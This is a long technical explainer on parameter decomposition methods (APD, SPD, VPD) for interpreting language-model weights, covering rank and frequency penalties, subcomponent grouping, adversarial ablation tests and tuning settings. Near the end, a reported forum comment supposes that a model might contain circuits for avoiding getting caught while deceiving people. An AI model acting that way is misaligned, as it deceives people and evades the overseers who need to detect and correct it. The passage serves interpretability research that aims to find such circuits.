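One could reasonably object to the factor for rank, because one number is enough to tell the receiver how much a component matters, whatever its rank. The merged component above should then take 10 + 8 = 18 bits. But without the factor, nothing penalises a component's size, and the message is shortest when the whole network is one component. A possible reply is that a component's attribution is built from the attributions of its rank-one pieces, and that the formula counts these as sent separately. However, the sender could add them up first, and it is unclear what the receiver would do with the separate numbers. One could also give up the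 derivation and penalise rank just because low-rank matrices are simpler.

In the 2026 version of the method, Bushnaq and colleagues give the factor a clearer meaning. They imagine a receiver who sees only one input and has no list of components to consult, so the sender has to transmit the matrices themselves. A rank-two component contains twice as many vectors as a rank-one component.

### Penalising rank

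Rank is a count, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, just like L0. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices whose reading directions are perpendicular to each other, as are their writing directions. The sizes of these pieces are the matrix's *singular values*, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. Braun and colleagues apply an Lp penalty to them, based on a measure called the *Schatten norm*:

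simplicity loss = sum over active components of Σ σᵖ

The inner sum runs over all the component's singular values σ, in every layer. The table compares two matrices of the same overall size, meaning that each matrix's squared singular values add up to 4.

| Singular values | Rank | Penalty at p = 0.5 | Penalty at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 2.38 | 2.83 |

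Both values of p favour the rank-one matrix, and a smaller p favours it more strongly. Braun and colleagues used p = 1 for the pentagon network.

Computing the singular values of every component at every training step would be slow, so APD stores each component as a sum of rank-one pieces and penalises the sizes of those pieces instead. This works because redundant pieces increase the penalty. At p = 0.5, the penalty for a rank-one matrix of size 2 is 1.41 if it is stored as one piece but 2 if stored as two identical pieces of size 1. Training therefore pushes the pieces towards the ones that define the singular values.

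Because the penalty acts on size, it causes shrinkage and works against the faithfulness loss. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features added to the shrinkage in the pentagon network, because each component picked up traces of other features to reproduce the noise in the output.

The penalty also has a bias towards computations that sit in a single layer. At p = 0.5, a component with one singular value of 2 in one layer has a penalty of 1.41. Spreading the same computation evenly over two layers, with a singular value of 1.41 in each, raises the penalty to 2.38, although the computation is no more complicated. Braun and colleagues may have seen this bias in their hand-built trigonometric network, where two components each lacked some of their weights in one layer and other components had absorbed them. That network was hard to decompose in any case, so poor training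 could also explain the result. APD can still find components that span layers despite the bias, as it did in a trained two-layer network.

Removing the bias would require a measure of simplicity that does not refer to layers. Braun and colleagues speculate that a variant of the *learning coefficient* might work. The learning coefficient measures how freely a network's weights can vary without worsening its performance.

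### Rank one by construction

In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard constraint. Every subcomponent has rank one, so the training loss needs no term for simplicity. The drawback is that SPD splits a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers into multiple subcomponents, which someone then has to regroup.

In the 2026 version, the subcomponents need not add up exactly to the original matrix, and a leftover matrix makes up the difference. The leftover can have any rank, so it could contain complicated machinery. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by always treating the leftover as unneeded, so that the network has to work without it, and by penalising its squared entries. This seems to have worked in their language model, where removing the leftovers and keeping all the subcomponents raised the prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

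Rank one turned out not to be simple enough. When Braun and colleagues tried the constraint on APD, they reasoned that a component of rank one could not fully handle two features, because that would take rank two. This is true of most pairs of circuits, but not if the two share a reading or a writing direction. Suppose that one circuit reads a "cat" direction a, another reads a "car" direction b, and both write to the same direction w:

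w aᵀ + w bᵀ = w (a + b)ᵀ

The sum has rank one, so a single subcomponent can hold both circuits. Limiting rank is therefore not enough to guarantee the result that Braun and colleagues described. They had argued that a simple and minimal decomposition would contain a cat mechanism and a car mechanism, and a "cat or car" mechanism only if the network had machinery dedicated to it.

The importance penalty, which increases with each subcomponent an input needs, does not separate the circuits either. If cats matter on four tokens and cars on four others, the merged subcomponent matters on eight tokens, the same total as two separate ones. If cats and cars coincide on one token, the merged subcomponent matters on seven tokens while the separate ones still total eight, so merging lowers the penalty.

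Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits form groups of eight that share exactly the same source neurons or the same target neurons. Each group adds up to a rank-one matrix, so the importance penalty is just as low for eight subcomponents that each implement eight circuits as for 64 that each implement one.

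The subcomponents with two unrelated roles, one for each sign of the inner activation, could arise in the same way. A subcomponent that reads a − b writes w when a is present and −w when b is present. The instructions for the language model that labelled the final subcomponents still include a warning that the two signs can have distinct roles.

### A higher price for frequent use

VPD, the 2026 method, adds a *frequency penalty* to separate such circuits. Let s be the number of tokens in a training batch on which a subcomponent matters. (Strictly, s is the sum of its importances, each raised to a power p.) Together, the importance penalty and the frequency penalty charge each subcomponent

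s + 0.5 × s × log₂(1 + s)

multiplied by a coefficient and divided by the number of tokens in the batch. The first term is the importance penalty. The second grows slightly faster than s, so a subcomponent that matters on many tokens pays more for each of them.

| Arrangement | Importance penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated circuits in one subcomponent, s = 8 | 8 | 20.7 |
| The same circuits in two subcomponents, s = 4 each | 8 | 17.3 |
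| One circuit cut into two halves, s = 8 each | 16 | 41.4 |

Separating unrelated circuits now lowers the penalty, but splitting a single circuit still doubles its penalty because every token that used the circuit needs both halves.

The incentive to keep circuits separate is weak, and it disappears if they share too many tokens. If the two circuits in the table share one token, the merged subcomponent has s = 7 and a penalty of 17.5, barely more than the 17.3 for separate subcomponents. If they share two, the merged penalty falls to 14.4, so merging is favored. In batches of 32,768 tokens, the size Bushnaq and colleagues used for training, merging two circuits that each matter on 1% of tokens lowers the penalty once they share about 16% of their tokens.

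The penalty per use is largest for general-purpose subcomponents. In a batch of that size, it is 8.5 for a subcomponent that matters on every token, compared with 3.5 for one that matters on a thousandth of the tokens. The penalty per use also depends on the batch size, because s is a count and not a proportion. Doubling the batch adds about 0.5 to the penalty per use, which has much the same effect as a stronger importance penalty.

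The formula cannot distinguish two unrelated circuits from one general circuit whose inputs never coincide. Suppose a subcomponent detects days of the week by reading the sum of seven perpendicular directions, one for each day. Splitting it into seven subcomponents would lower the penalty, even if the rest of the network treats all the days alike. The general subcomponent stays whole if it reads something the days have in common, because each of the seven pieces would then respond to every day and the network would need them all at once.

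The argument for using a logarithm comes from the precision needed to write down the weights. If you store each number in a subcomponent with b bits, the rounding error is roughly proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that this error does no harm on tokens where the subcomponent is unneeded, and that on each of the other s tokens it changes the output by an amount proportional to the error raised to some power n. To keep the total damage below a fixed limit,

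b must be at least (log₂ s) / n + a constant

With n = 2, a subcomponent that matters on 16 times as many tokens needs two more bits per number. If the description of every token includes the subcomponents it uses, the description of a batch contains those extra bits s times, which gives a term proportional to s log₂ s.

This argument assumes that an error of a given size does equal damage in every subcomponent and on every token that needs that subcomponent, which is unlikely in a real network. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice. In their experience, too low a coefficient tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each doing several jobs.

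### Grouping pieces into components

Some mechanisms really do need more than one rank-one piece. The 50 subcomponents that SPD found for the output matrix of its 100-feature network are an example, since they mean nothing individually. In the toy networks, researchers could see which pieces belonged together. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues group the subcomponents after training, using a version of the description-length formula:

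cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r)

Here k is the number of groups, r is the number of subcomponents in a group, and s is the number of tokens that need at least one of them. Suppose every input needs all 50 output subcomponents and there are 100 others. Naming the 50 separately takes 50 × log₂ 150, or about 361 bits per input, while naming them as one group takes under 7 bits. The second term stays the same because the group still contains 50 subcomponents.

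The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks one of the five or so cheapest merges at random, because always taking the cheapest could lead to a poor grouping that no single merge improves. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the stage at which further merging stopped lowering the cost. (The printed formula for the cost of a merge uses the symbol for tokens that need both groups. It makes sense only if it counts tokens that need either.)

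To choose α, one can ask how often two subcomponents should coincide before they count as one. Suppose that each matters on the same number of tokens, and that a share q of those tokens need both. Merging them lowers the cost if

α < q / (1 − q) × (log₂ k) / 2

With 10,000 groups, α = 6.6 merges pairs that share more than about half of their tokens, and α = 60 merges only those that share more than about 90%.

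This rule leaves out a small saving that can matter for rare subcomponents. Every merge reduces k, which slightly shortens the names of all the other groups. For example, two subcomponents might each matter on one token in 1,000, but never on the same token, in a model that needs 205 subcomponents per token. With 10,000 groups and α = 6.6, merging them adds about 0.013 bits per token for the extra rank but saves about 0.030 bits on names. The full formula therefore favours merging them even though they are unrelated. Giving frequently used groups shorter names would remove most of that saving.

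Bushnaq and colleagues point out a different weakness, which is that the formula only measures whether subcomponents matter on the same token. Many attention circuits work across tokens. In the network that finds a repeated token and copies what followed it, one step happens at the earlier position and another at the later one. The subcomponents for the two steps may never matter on the same token, in which case the formula would not favor grouping them.

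Grouping after training also makes the training stricter than necessary. Two pieces of one unneeded mechanism get separate masks, so the output has to stay about the same when either piece is removed alone. If training treated them as one component, a single mask would scale both.

Some evidence from toy networks suggests that joint use is a good signal for grouping subcomponents. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of similarity on 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. Each method received the correct number of groups in advance. A perfect grouping would score 1, and chance would score 0. Grouping by how strongly the importances coincide scored 0.99. Grouping by how similarly small changes to each subcomponent affect the output, which Mayner had expected to work best, scored −0.01.

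Rounding the importances to 0 or 1 before grouping made the score depend on the cutoff. The score was 0.98 with a cutoff of 0.1, but fell to 0.76 with 0.01, the default used by Bushnaq and colleagues. The size of the drop is uncertain and the networks are small, but a higher cutoff, or none, seems worth trying.

These toy networks process one input at a time, so the problem with circuits that span several tokens cannot appear in them. Mayner also constructed 27 decompositions in which knowing which components were used together gave no information about the correct groups. On these, grouping components by joint use did no better than chance, while grouping them by comparing their effects on the output scored 0.36.

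On the four-layer language model, grouping by joint use again beat the alternatives. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the expected next word. Ablating the groups selected for this behaviour made "her" over a million times less likely, while ablating groups from two gradient-based methods made it only five or six times less likely. But ablating the groups based on joint use also disrupted predictions on unrelated text more, so part of their effect may come from general components that many predictions depend on.

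If the individual subcomponents were arbitrary but the groups were real, different training runs should agree much more on the groups than on the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues found only slightly more agreement. The average cosine similarity between the best matches from different runs was 0.28 for single subcomponents and 0.32 for groups. They did not tune α carefully, so better groups may exist. They also suggest that a network might have many equally good decompositions. They rarely used the groups in their own analyses, because most subcomponents were understandable without them.

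### Short weights or short computations

All these measures count weights, but researchers want to understand what the network computes with them. Suppose on some input, subcomponent A sends 3 into a neuron and subcomponent B sends −2 into the same neuron, which outputs 1 after the ReLU. If A and B fed separate neurons, the outputs would be 3 and 0. Both arrangements can have the same ranks and frequencies, so their penalties can be equal. But when A and B share a neuron, researchers can't tell what A does without also knowing what B does.

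Bushnaq and colleagues concede that short weights are only a proxy for short computations, and they see no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best proxies. The frequency penalty fixes one failure of rank, but there may be others that nobody has noticed. Their preliminary measurements suggest that subcomponents interact more simply at the nonlinear steps than they could in the worst case. They suspect that the ablation training helps, because it is hard to remove many subcomponents safely if they all affect one another.

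The penalties also leave out the rule that decides when a subcomponent matters. In VPD, that rule is a separate transformer that takes the target network's activations as input and predicts all the importances. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target network. This doesn't necessarily make the decomposition wrong, because the output has to stay the same when unneeded subcomponents are left on, which limits how much of the network's computation the predictor can do through its choice of masks. But a person who wants to know when a subcomponent matters has to work it out from examples, and the penalties don't account for that work.

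*Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) describes each component by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the function that gives its importance in context, so this function is part of the component. The component's contribution at a token is its inner activation multiplied by its importance. Two components with nearly the same weights can therefore differ in complexity if one matters whenever the direction it reads is present and the other matters only in contexts that are hard to describe.

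## Testing that the components called unused are unused

The importance penalty falls whenever training marks another component as unneeded, even if the network needs it. Only the reconstruction loss discourages such errors, and how strongly it does so depends on which ablations it includes. If training only tests removing all the components marked as unneeded together, a decomposition can score perfectly on both losses and still have nothing to do with how the network works.

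### A lookup table that passes the easy test

The lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe for whole networks can also be built for a small layer. Suppose the layer takes two numbers and passes them on unchanged, and the training data consists of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in equal proportions. A decomposition that reflects how the layer works has one rank-one component for each number. The first two inputs use one component each and (1, 1) uses both, so the average is 1.33 components per input.

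To build the lookup table instead, take each training input x with its correct output y and define the component

θ = y xᵀ / ‖x‖²

This component reads the direction of x and writes y, so on x it produces exactly the right output. The three components are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, in the order of the inputs above. A fourth component, the remainder R, is the original matrix minus these three, so all four sum to the original matrix. Each θ is assigned an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 elsewhere, and R is assigned an importance of 0 everywhere. Every input then needs only one component, which is as sparse as possible, and the reconstruction is perfect.

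In a layer this small, θ₁ and θ₂ happen to match the honest components. With thousands of training inputs, nearly all the components would fit only one input, as θ₃ does.

The table shows what happens on the input (1, 1) if some of the supposedly unneeded components stay on alongside θ₃.

| Left on besides θ₃ | Output (correct: (1, 1)) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) |
| θ₁ | (2, 1) |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | (2, 2) |
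| R | (0, 0) |
| θ₁, θ₂ and R | (1, 1) |
| θ₁, θ₂ and R, all at half strength | (1, 1) |

The output is correct when all three components are fully on, fully off, or partly scaled down together. It goes wrong only when they change separately.

### Removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same no matter which unneeded components are removed, fully or partially. They call this *mechanistic faithfulness*. If an input doesn't need n of the components, there are 2ⁿ combinations of them to keep or remove, not counting partial removal, and removing all n tests only one. In their language model, n is around 9,800 on an average token.

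Under this requirement, the lookup table is no longer sparse. On the input (1, 1), each of the four components changes the output by itself, so all four count as needed. The other two inputs need three components each. The average number needed rises from 1 to 3.33, while the honest decomposition stays at 1.33 and so now has the lower penalty. VPD is stricter still, because it always treats the remainder as unneeded, which makes the lookup table fail outright.

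Under the stricter demand, two components that cancel each other also both count as needed. Suppose component A adds 1 to an output and component B subtracts 1. Removing both would do no harm, but removing or editing A alone would change the output, so calling A unneeded would mislead anyone who then removed or edited it.

The stricter requirement should also prevent feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a mechanism that properly takes two subcomponents, and suppose that training instead splits it into many, each fitted to a different activation, with only one marked as needed at a time. θ₃ is one such piece. When the other pieces are partly on, the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction. Autoencoders and transcoders are not tested this way, because an inactive latent contributes nothing and training never switches it on. In the language model, VPD left most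 of its extra subcomponents unused, which supports the argument.

One apparent counterexample was the output matrix of the 100-feature toy network, which SPD split when the penalty was too large. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of the splitting to an error in how SPD limited the importances. To keep gradients flowing, SPD let an importance fall slightly below 0, which allowed negative masks. A negative mask subtracts a component rather than ablating it. VPD holds the importance at 0 and lets a small gradient through only when that gradient would raise the importance. With this change, the splitting largely disappeared.

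Another reason for the demand is that it lets people combine explanations. Suppose one input needs the set of components S₁ and another needs S₂. If unneeded components can stay on without harming the output, the combined set S₁ ∪ S₂ gives the right output on both inputs. People could then start by explaining how the network handles single inputs, build up to a narrow skill such as closing brackets, and eventually explain the whole network.

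The lookup table's explanations cannot be combined this way. In the lookup table, θ₁ explains (1, 0) and θ₃ explains (1, 1). Each component gives the correct output for its own input when it is on alone, but with both on, the layer wrongly outputs (1.5, 0.5) for the first input and (2, 1) for the second. The genuine components for the same two inputs combine without error.

### What the weaker checks miss

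A network has too many combinations of masks to test them all, so training and evaluation have to use a sample of them. The cancelling pair shows how much the choice of sample matters. If A has mask a and B has mask b, the squared error is (a − b)². The table gives this error under three checks, for one pair and for 100 pairs that act on the same output.

| Check | One pair | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
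| Remove everything unneeded | 0 | 0 |
| Random masks, on average | 0.17 | 17 |
| Worst possible masks | 1 | 10,000 |

Random masks detect the problem but understate it more as the number of pairs grows, because the random differences mostly cancel. An adversary can choose masks that make all the differences add in the same direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar gap in their language model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, they froze the decomposition and searched for a new, smaller set of importances that still made "her" likely. They repeated the search with different masks and tested each result. The table gives the probability of "her" in each test.

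| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents kept | Everything else removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The importances themselves | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | Not given | Not given | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents look like an excellent explanation. Some pass to the next position the information that the princess is female, and the rest recognise "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". The probability of "her" is 0.895 when everything else is off, but only 0.275 with random masks.

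But six subcomponents doing better than the whole network is suspicious. The full network contains pathways that favour other words, and other parts that suppress them. The search could switch off both, so the small set does not account for either. When an adversary switches some of them back on, the prediction collapses. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower the prediction's probability below what the full network gives.

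A collapse under adversarial masks could also mean that the adversary exploited harmless noise. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial masks only on subcomponents that the original decomposition marked as needed somewhere in the prompt, and random masks on all the others.

Another of their prompts gives more direct evidence, because they also ablate the target network itself. In the text "< u , v", the network gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that write the output of the second attention layer at "v" lowers this to 0.015. In a pruned set of 158 subcomponents, the same removal lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1 when everything outside the set is off. Testing only with everything outside the set off would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network doesn't use these subcomponents.

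In a post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that these results cast doubt on most other methods for finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Those methods usually remove as much as they can, or ablate at random, without an adversary. The paper does not test any of them, so its results are a reason to repeat the adversarial check on them, but not evidence that a particular result is wrong.

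Removing all the components called unused can still be a useful measurement, as long as it isn't also a training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding this check to the training loss makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial but doesn't capture more of the network's computation. Tests with random masks are harder to game, and tests with adversarial masks are harder still.

### Searching for the worst masks

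VPD uses the same mask as SPD, m = g + (1 − g)r. It still draws r at random, but it also uses an adversary that chooses r to maximize the reconstruction loss.

The adversary uses *projected gradient ascent*. It calculates how the loss changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that raises the loss, and resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. For the cancelling pair with both importances at 0, the masks equal the values of r. If they start at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the squared error is 0.01, and its slopes are 0.2 for a and −0.2 for b. With a step size of 1, the masks move to 0.8 and 0.3, and the error rises to 0.25. The slopes are now 1 and −1, so the next step would give 1.8 and −0.7. The projection changes these to 1 and 0, which is the worst case, with an error of 1.

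In a real network, the search may stop at a combination that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A high loss proves that harmful masks exist, but a low loss does not rule them out.

An adversary with complete freedom would also reject decompositions that most researchers would accept. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input does not use still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add noise of size 0.001 with a random sign. Most of the noise cancels, typically leaving a total of about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the adversary removes every circuit with negative noise and keeps the 5,000 or so with positive noise, the total is 5. With a million idle circuits, the typical total would be 1 and the adversary could reach 500, so the problem gets worse in larger networks.

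For this reason, VPD's evaluation makes the adversary use one value of r per subcomponent for a whole batch. Because the noise has different signs on different inputs, if the adversary picks 5,000 circuits whose noise is positive on one input, their total on an unrelated input is again only about 0.07. The adversary can still expose a cancelling pair that appears on many inputs, because the same two masks work every time. The rule also means that the adversary sets only about 39,000 numbers for a batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each, compared with about 2.5 billion if it could choose separately for each token.

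Starting a new search on every training batch would take too much compute. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set of values for each position in the batch and carry it over to the next batch, where the same position holds a different text. The adversary takes three gradient steps on these values for each training step. Because the texts keep changing, it has little chance to exploit the noise in any one of them. But the decomposition could adapt in a way that keeps this long-running adversary stuck at a poor choice of masks, so the evaluation starts a new search on each batch and takes more steps.

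### What the adversary finds

To test whether the adversary matters in training, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their main run without it, keeping the other settings the same. Adversarial training gave much better predictions, especially at small values of r, where the unneeded subcomponents are almost completely off. They also report that without adversarial training, an adversary can find masks that make the network's predictions worse than random ones.

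The difference at small r probably comes from the large number of subcomponents. The average of 9,800 random numbers between 0 and 1 almost always lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Random masks therefore leave about half of the unneeded material on at nearly every token, so training includes very few cases where most of it is off.

Adversarial training did not make the decomposition fully robust. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the target network's, measured by KL divergence, as the adversary took more steps during evaluation. The last column converts each divergence into the factor by which the ablations lower the probability of a next token, as a geometric average weighted by the target network's predictions.

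| Adversary's steps | KL divergence | Probabilities fall by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 47 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 320 | 40.2 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

A network that always gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked network does much worse than this, even though the adversary has changed only subcomponents that were supposed not to matter. But at 20 steps, the masked network's text is not complete nonsense.

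Noise alone is unlikely to explain these failures, because the adversary has to use the same values of r for the whole batch. They may occur partly because VPD tests rank-one pieces separately even when they belong to one larger component, which is stricter than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but expect that much more robustness is possible.

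They suggest a better adversary that concentrates on promising combinations, such as the subcomponents needed for other inputs in the same batch. This would also test the combinations that matter most for joining explanations, since S₁ ∪ S₂ consists of the subcomponents needed for one input and those needed for another.

### How much robustness is enough

Requiring too little robustness means that explanations of single inputs may not combine, while requiring too much rules out short descriptions that leave out only noise. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much to require, or whether their own decomposition is robust enough for its explanations to combine. They suggest a practical standard based on the ablations people are likely to make and the inputs for which they care about the result.

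If someone removes a model's knowledge of biology by ablating subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology, the edited model should behave as before on everything else. The chosen ablations are very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input, and if they did, the model would fail on that input and few others. A systematic flaw could cause failures on many inputs, so the test needs to detect systematic flaws.

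Under this standard, a description can leave out idle circuits even though they slightly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that such a description is only mostly faithful, but they think leaving the circuits out is usually worthwhile, because the description is much shorter and still predicts the network's behaviour in almost every case of interest.

The standard is more convincing when a person chooses the ablations than when an optimiser does. The search that reduced "The princess lost" to six subcomponents selected ablations for a particular effect, and it arrived at a set that people would be unlikely to find by chance. Automating such searches requires more robustness than removing a few subcomponents by hand.

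A commenter on the Alignment Forum raised a more basic doubt about relying on components that matter on only a few tokens, because the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many. The commenter gave the example of circuits that a model uses to avoid getting caught deceiving people. These might matter on about 1 in 10,000 tokens during the original training on text, but much more often after later training.

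The reply in the discussion of the post by Bushnaq and colleagues was that VPD can find components in constant use. In one attention layer, it captured the general behavior of attending to the previous token with two subcomponents, both of which matter on nearly every token. But according to the reply, the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. Circuits used less often should be separable in theory, unless they always occur together, but how well training does this in practice is unknown.

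The ablation test cannot show whether a decomposition has separated circuits that are active on every token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on every token always has a mask of 1, so neither random nor adversarial masking removes any part of it. If it contains two unrelated circuits, the decomposition can still pass the test perfectly.

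## Setting the penalty strengths for a language model

Training a decomposition requires choosing a coefficient for each loss, and the right values differ between networks. Bushnaq and colleagues report the settings, final losses and tuning advice for one complete VPD run on their four-layer language model, in enough detail to work out what each coefficient did.

The run covers 24 weight matrices, six in each layer. Two of the six belong to the MLP, one leading into its neurons and one leading out. The other four handle attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The 24 matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Nearly all the remaining parameters are in the table that converts between tokens and vectors, which VPD does not decompose.

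Each layer starts with 9,728 subcomponents, for a total of 38,912. The two MLP matrices get 3,072 and 3,584, the query and key matrices 512 each, and the value and output matrices 1,024 each. These subcomponents contain 121 million numbers, over four times as many as the weights they have to reproduce.

The first 400 training steps fit the subcomponents to the weights, without masks or penalties. The main training stage then takes 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens per batch. At every token, VPD masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, from one to all of them, and leaves the others unchanged. SPD's second reconstruction loss required a separate run through the network for each matrix, which would add 24 runs per step here.

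The whole run uses 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the target network. But the transformer that predicts the importances is eight times as large as the target network. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training this transformer alone takes about twice as much compute as training the target network did.

### Where the final loss comes from

VPD's training loss has five terms. The code computes the importance and frequency penalties together, using the earlier formula s + 0.5 × s × log₂(1 + s), and multiplies the result by 0.0002, so the frequency penalty has an effective coefficient of 0.0001. The table gives each term's value at the last training step and its contribution to the total.

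| Term | Coefficient | Final value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with random masks | 0.5 | 0.2419 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction with adversarial masks | 0.5 | 0.5733 | 0.29 |
| Importance and frequency penalties | 0.0002 | 1,102 | 0.22 |
| Weight difference | 10⁷ | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |

The contributions add up to 24.63, and Bushnaq and colleagues report a total of 24.62. Rounding in the weight-difference term is enough to explain the gap.

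That term supplies about 97% of the total, but its large share doesn't mean that the subcomponents fit the weights badly. Its value of 0.0000024 is a mean squared difference over 28 million weights, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.0015 per weight. The coefficient looks enormous mainly because the loss is a mean. An equivalent coefficient on the sum of the squared differences would be about 0.35.

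The total is nearly useless for tracking a run's progress, though. A 3% fall in the weight-difference term would lower the total by 0.72, more than all the other terms contribute together. Someone watching only the total could miss the reconstruction failing completely, so it makes sense to plot each term separately.

### What one use of a subcomponent costs

Suppose that 1% of tokens need a particular subcomponent, and that its importance is 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, s is then about 328, and each use costs

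0.0002 × (1 + 0.5 × log₂ 329) ≈ 0.0010

The importance penalty accounts for 0.0002 of this and the frequency penalty for the other 0.0008. The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies.

| Tokens that need the subcomponent | s | Cost per use | Share from the frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32,768 | 0.0017 | 88% |
| 10% | 3,277 | 0.0014 | 85% |
| 1% | 328 | 0.0010 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 33 | 0.0007 | 72% |
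| One per batch | 1 | 0.0003 | 33% |

Although the frequency penalty has the smaller coefficient, it makes up most of the penalty on all but the rarest subcomponents. The penalties per subcomponent are also consistent with the reported total contribution of 0.22, which comes to about 0.0011 for each of the 205 subcomponents that an average token needs.

Because the two reconstruction coefficients add up to 1, these penalties can be compared directly with the KL divergence. Marking the subcomponent as unneeded on one more token lowers the loss if the resulting increase in KL divergence, summed over all affected tokens, is less than about 0.001. The exact threshold at this frequency is closer to 0.0012, because dropping one use also slightly reduces the penalty on each remaining use. A divergence of 0.001 means that the probability of the next token falls by about a tenth of a percent. VPD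 will therefore keep a subcomponent with a very small effect on the output, as long as the effect is consistent enough for the predictor to learn.

The penalty per use depends on the batch size. For a subcomponent needed on 1% of tokens, it would be about a fifth lower with a batch of 8,192 tokens. Using the published settings with smaller batches will therefore probably leave more subcomponents active.

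### Lowering p from 2.0 to 0.4

Both penalties raise each importance to a power p, which VPD lowers in equal steps from 2.0 at the start of the main run to 0.4 at the end. An importance of 1 always counts as 1, but 0.1 goes from counting as 0.01 at the start to 0.40 at the end, and 0.01 goes from 0.0001 to 0.16.

Early in training, leaving many subcomponents slightly on adds almost nothing to the importance penalty, which gives the predictor time to learn which ones matter. By the end, a slight importance incurs a large fraction of the penalty for an importance of 1, which favors importances of zero or close to 1. The penalty's downward push on an importance of 0.01 is about 300 times as strong at the end as at the start. The push on an importance of 1 falls to a fifth of its starting strength, which should reduce the penalty's tendency to hold the importances of needed subcomponents below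 1.

VPD's penalty does not reward splitting, so p can start above 1, the starting value for the autoencoders of Karvonen and colleagues. In VPD, p reaches 1 after 250,000 of the 400,000 steps. VPD also keeps the penalty's coefficient fixed instead of rescaling it as p falls, so the penalty on intermediate importances grows during the run.

As a result, the number of active subcomponents starts high and keeps falling, so an early count is a poor guide to the final one. Bushnaq and colleagues find that the early value of the importance penalty is a better guide. They recommend tuning the coefficient rather than the schedule for p.

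### What to tune first

Both reconstruction coefficients can stay at 0.5, which fixes the scale for everything else. Random masks have two jobs here: they mainly keep training from stalling near the start, and they also stop it from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model:

1. the coefficient of the importance penalty
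2. the learning rate
3. the adversary's learning rate
4. the coefficient of the frequency penalty
5. the number of subcomponents
6. the coefficient of the weight difference

In their experience, the top three take the most work to tune. The learning rate was 0.00005 in this run and fell to a tenth of that by the end. The adversary's rate was 0.01, and its best value depends on the main learning rate.

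For the frequency penalty, they suggest starting at half the importance coefficient. Raising it also makes the decomposition sparser, which may require lowering the importance coefficient. Making the two coefficients equal, for example, would raise the penalty per use by 81% at a frequency of 1%. Lowering both from 0.0002 to 0.00011 would undo that increase.

The number of subcomponents matters less, as long as there are enough. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting a trial run with too many and plotting the average importance of each one on a logarithmic scale. The plot usually drops sharply between the subcomponents in use and the rest. Training seems to work best with at most about twice as many as the network needs. This is not a strict limit, since their own run started with almost four times as many as it kept. They also tried half, twice and four times that starting number, and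 sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same.

The weight-difference coefficient is the easiest to set. One starts with a low value and repeatedly multiplies it by ten until the subcomponents, with every mask set to 1, predict almost as well as the original network. A value much larger than necessary does little harm, though an extreme one can interfere with training.

The importance coefficient is much harder to guess in advance. The table compares the values from several runs, including the SPD toy networks of Bushnaq and colleagues and two SPD runs by Christensen and Smith. Multiplying every coefficient by the same number does not change which decomposition has the lowest loss, so the last column shows the importance coefficient divided by the sum of the reconstruction coefficients.

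| Network | p | Importance coefficient | Relative to reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 100 features through 50 neurons | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
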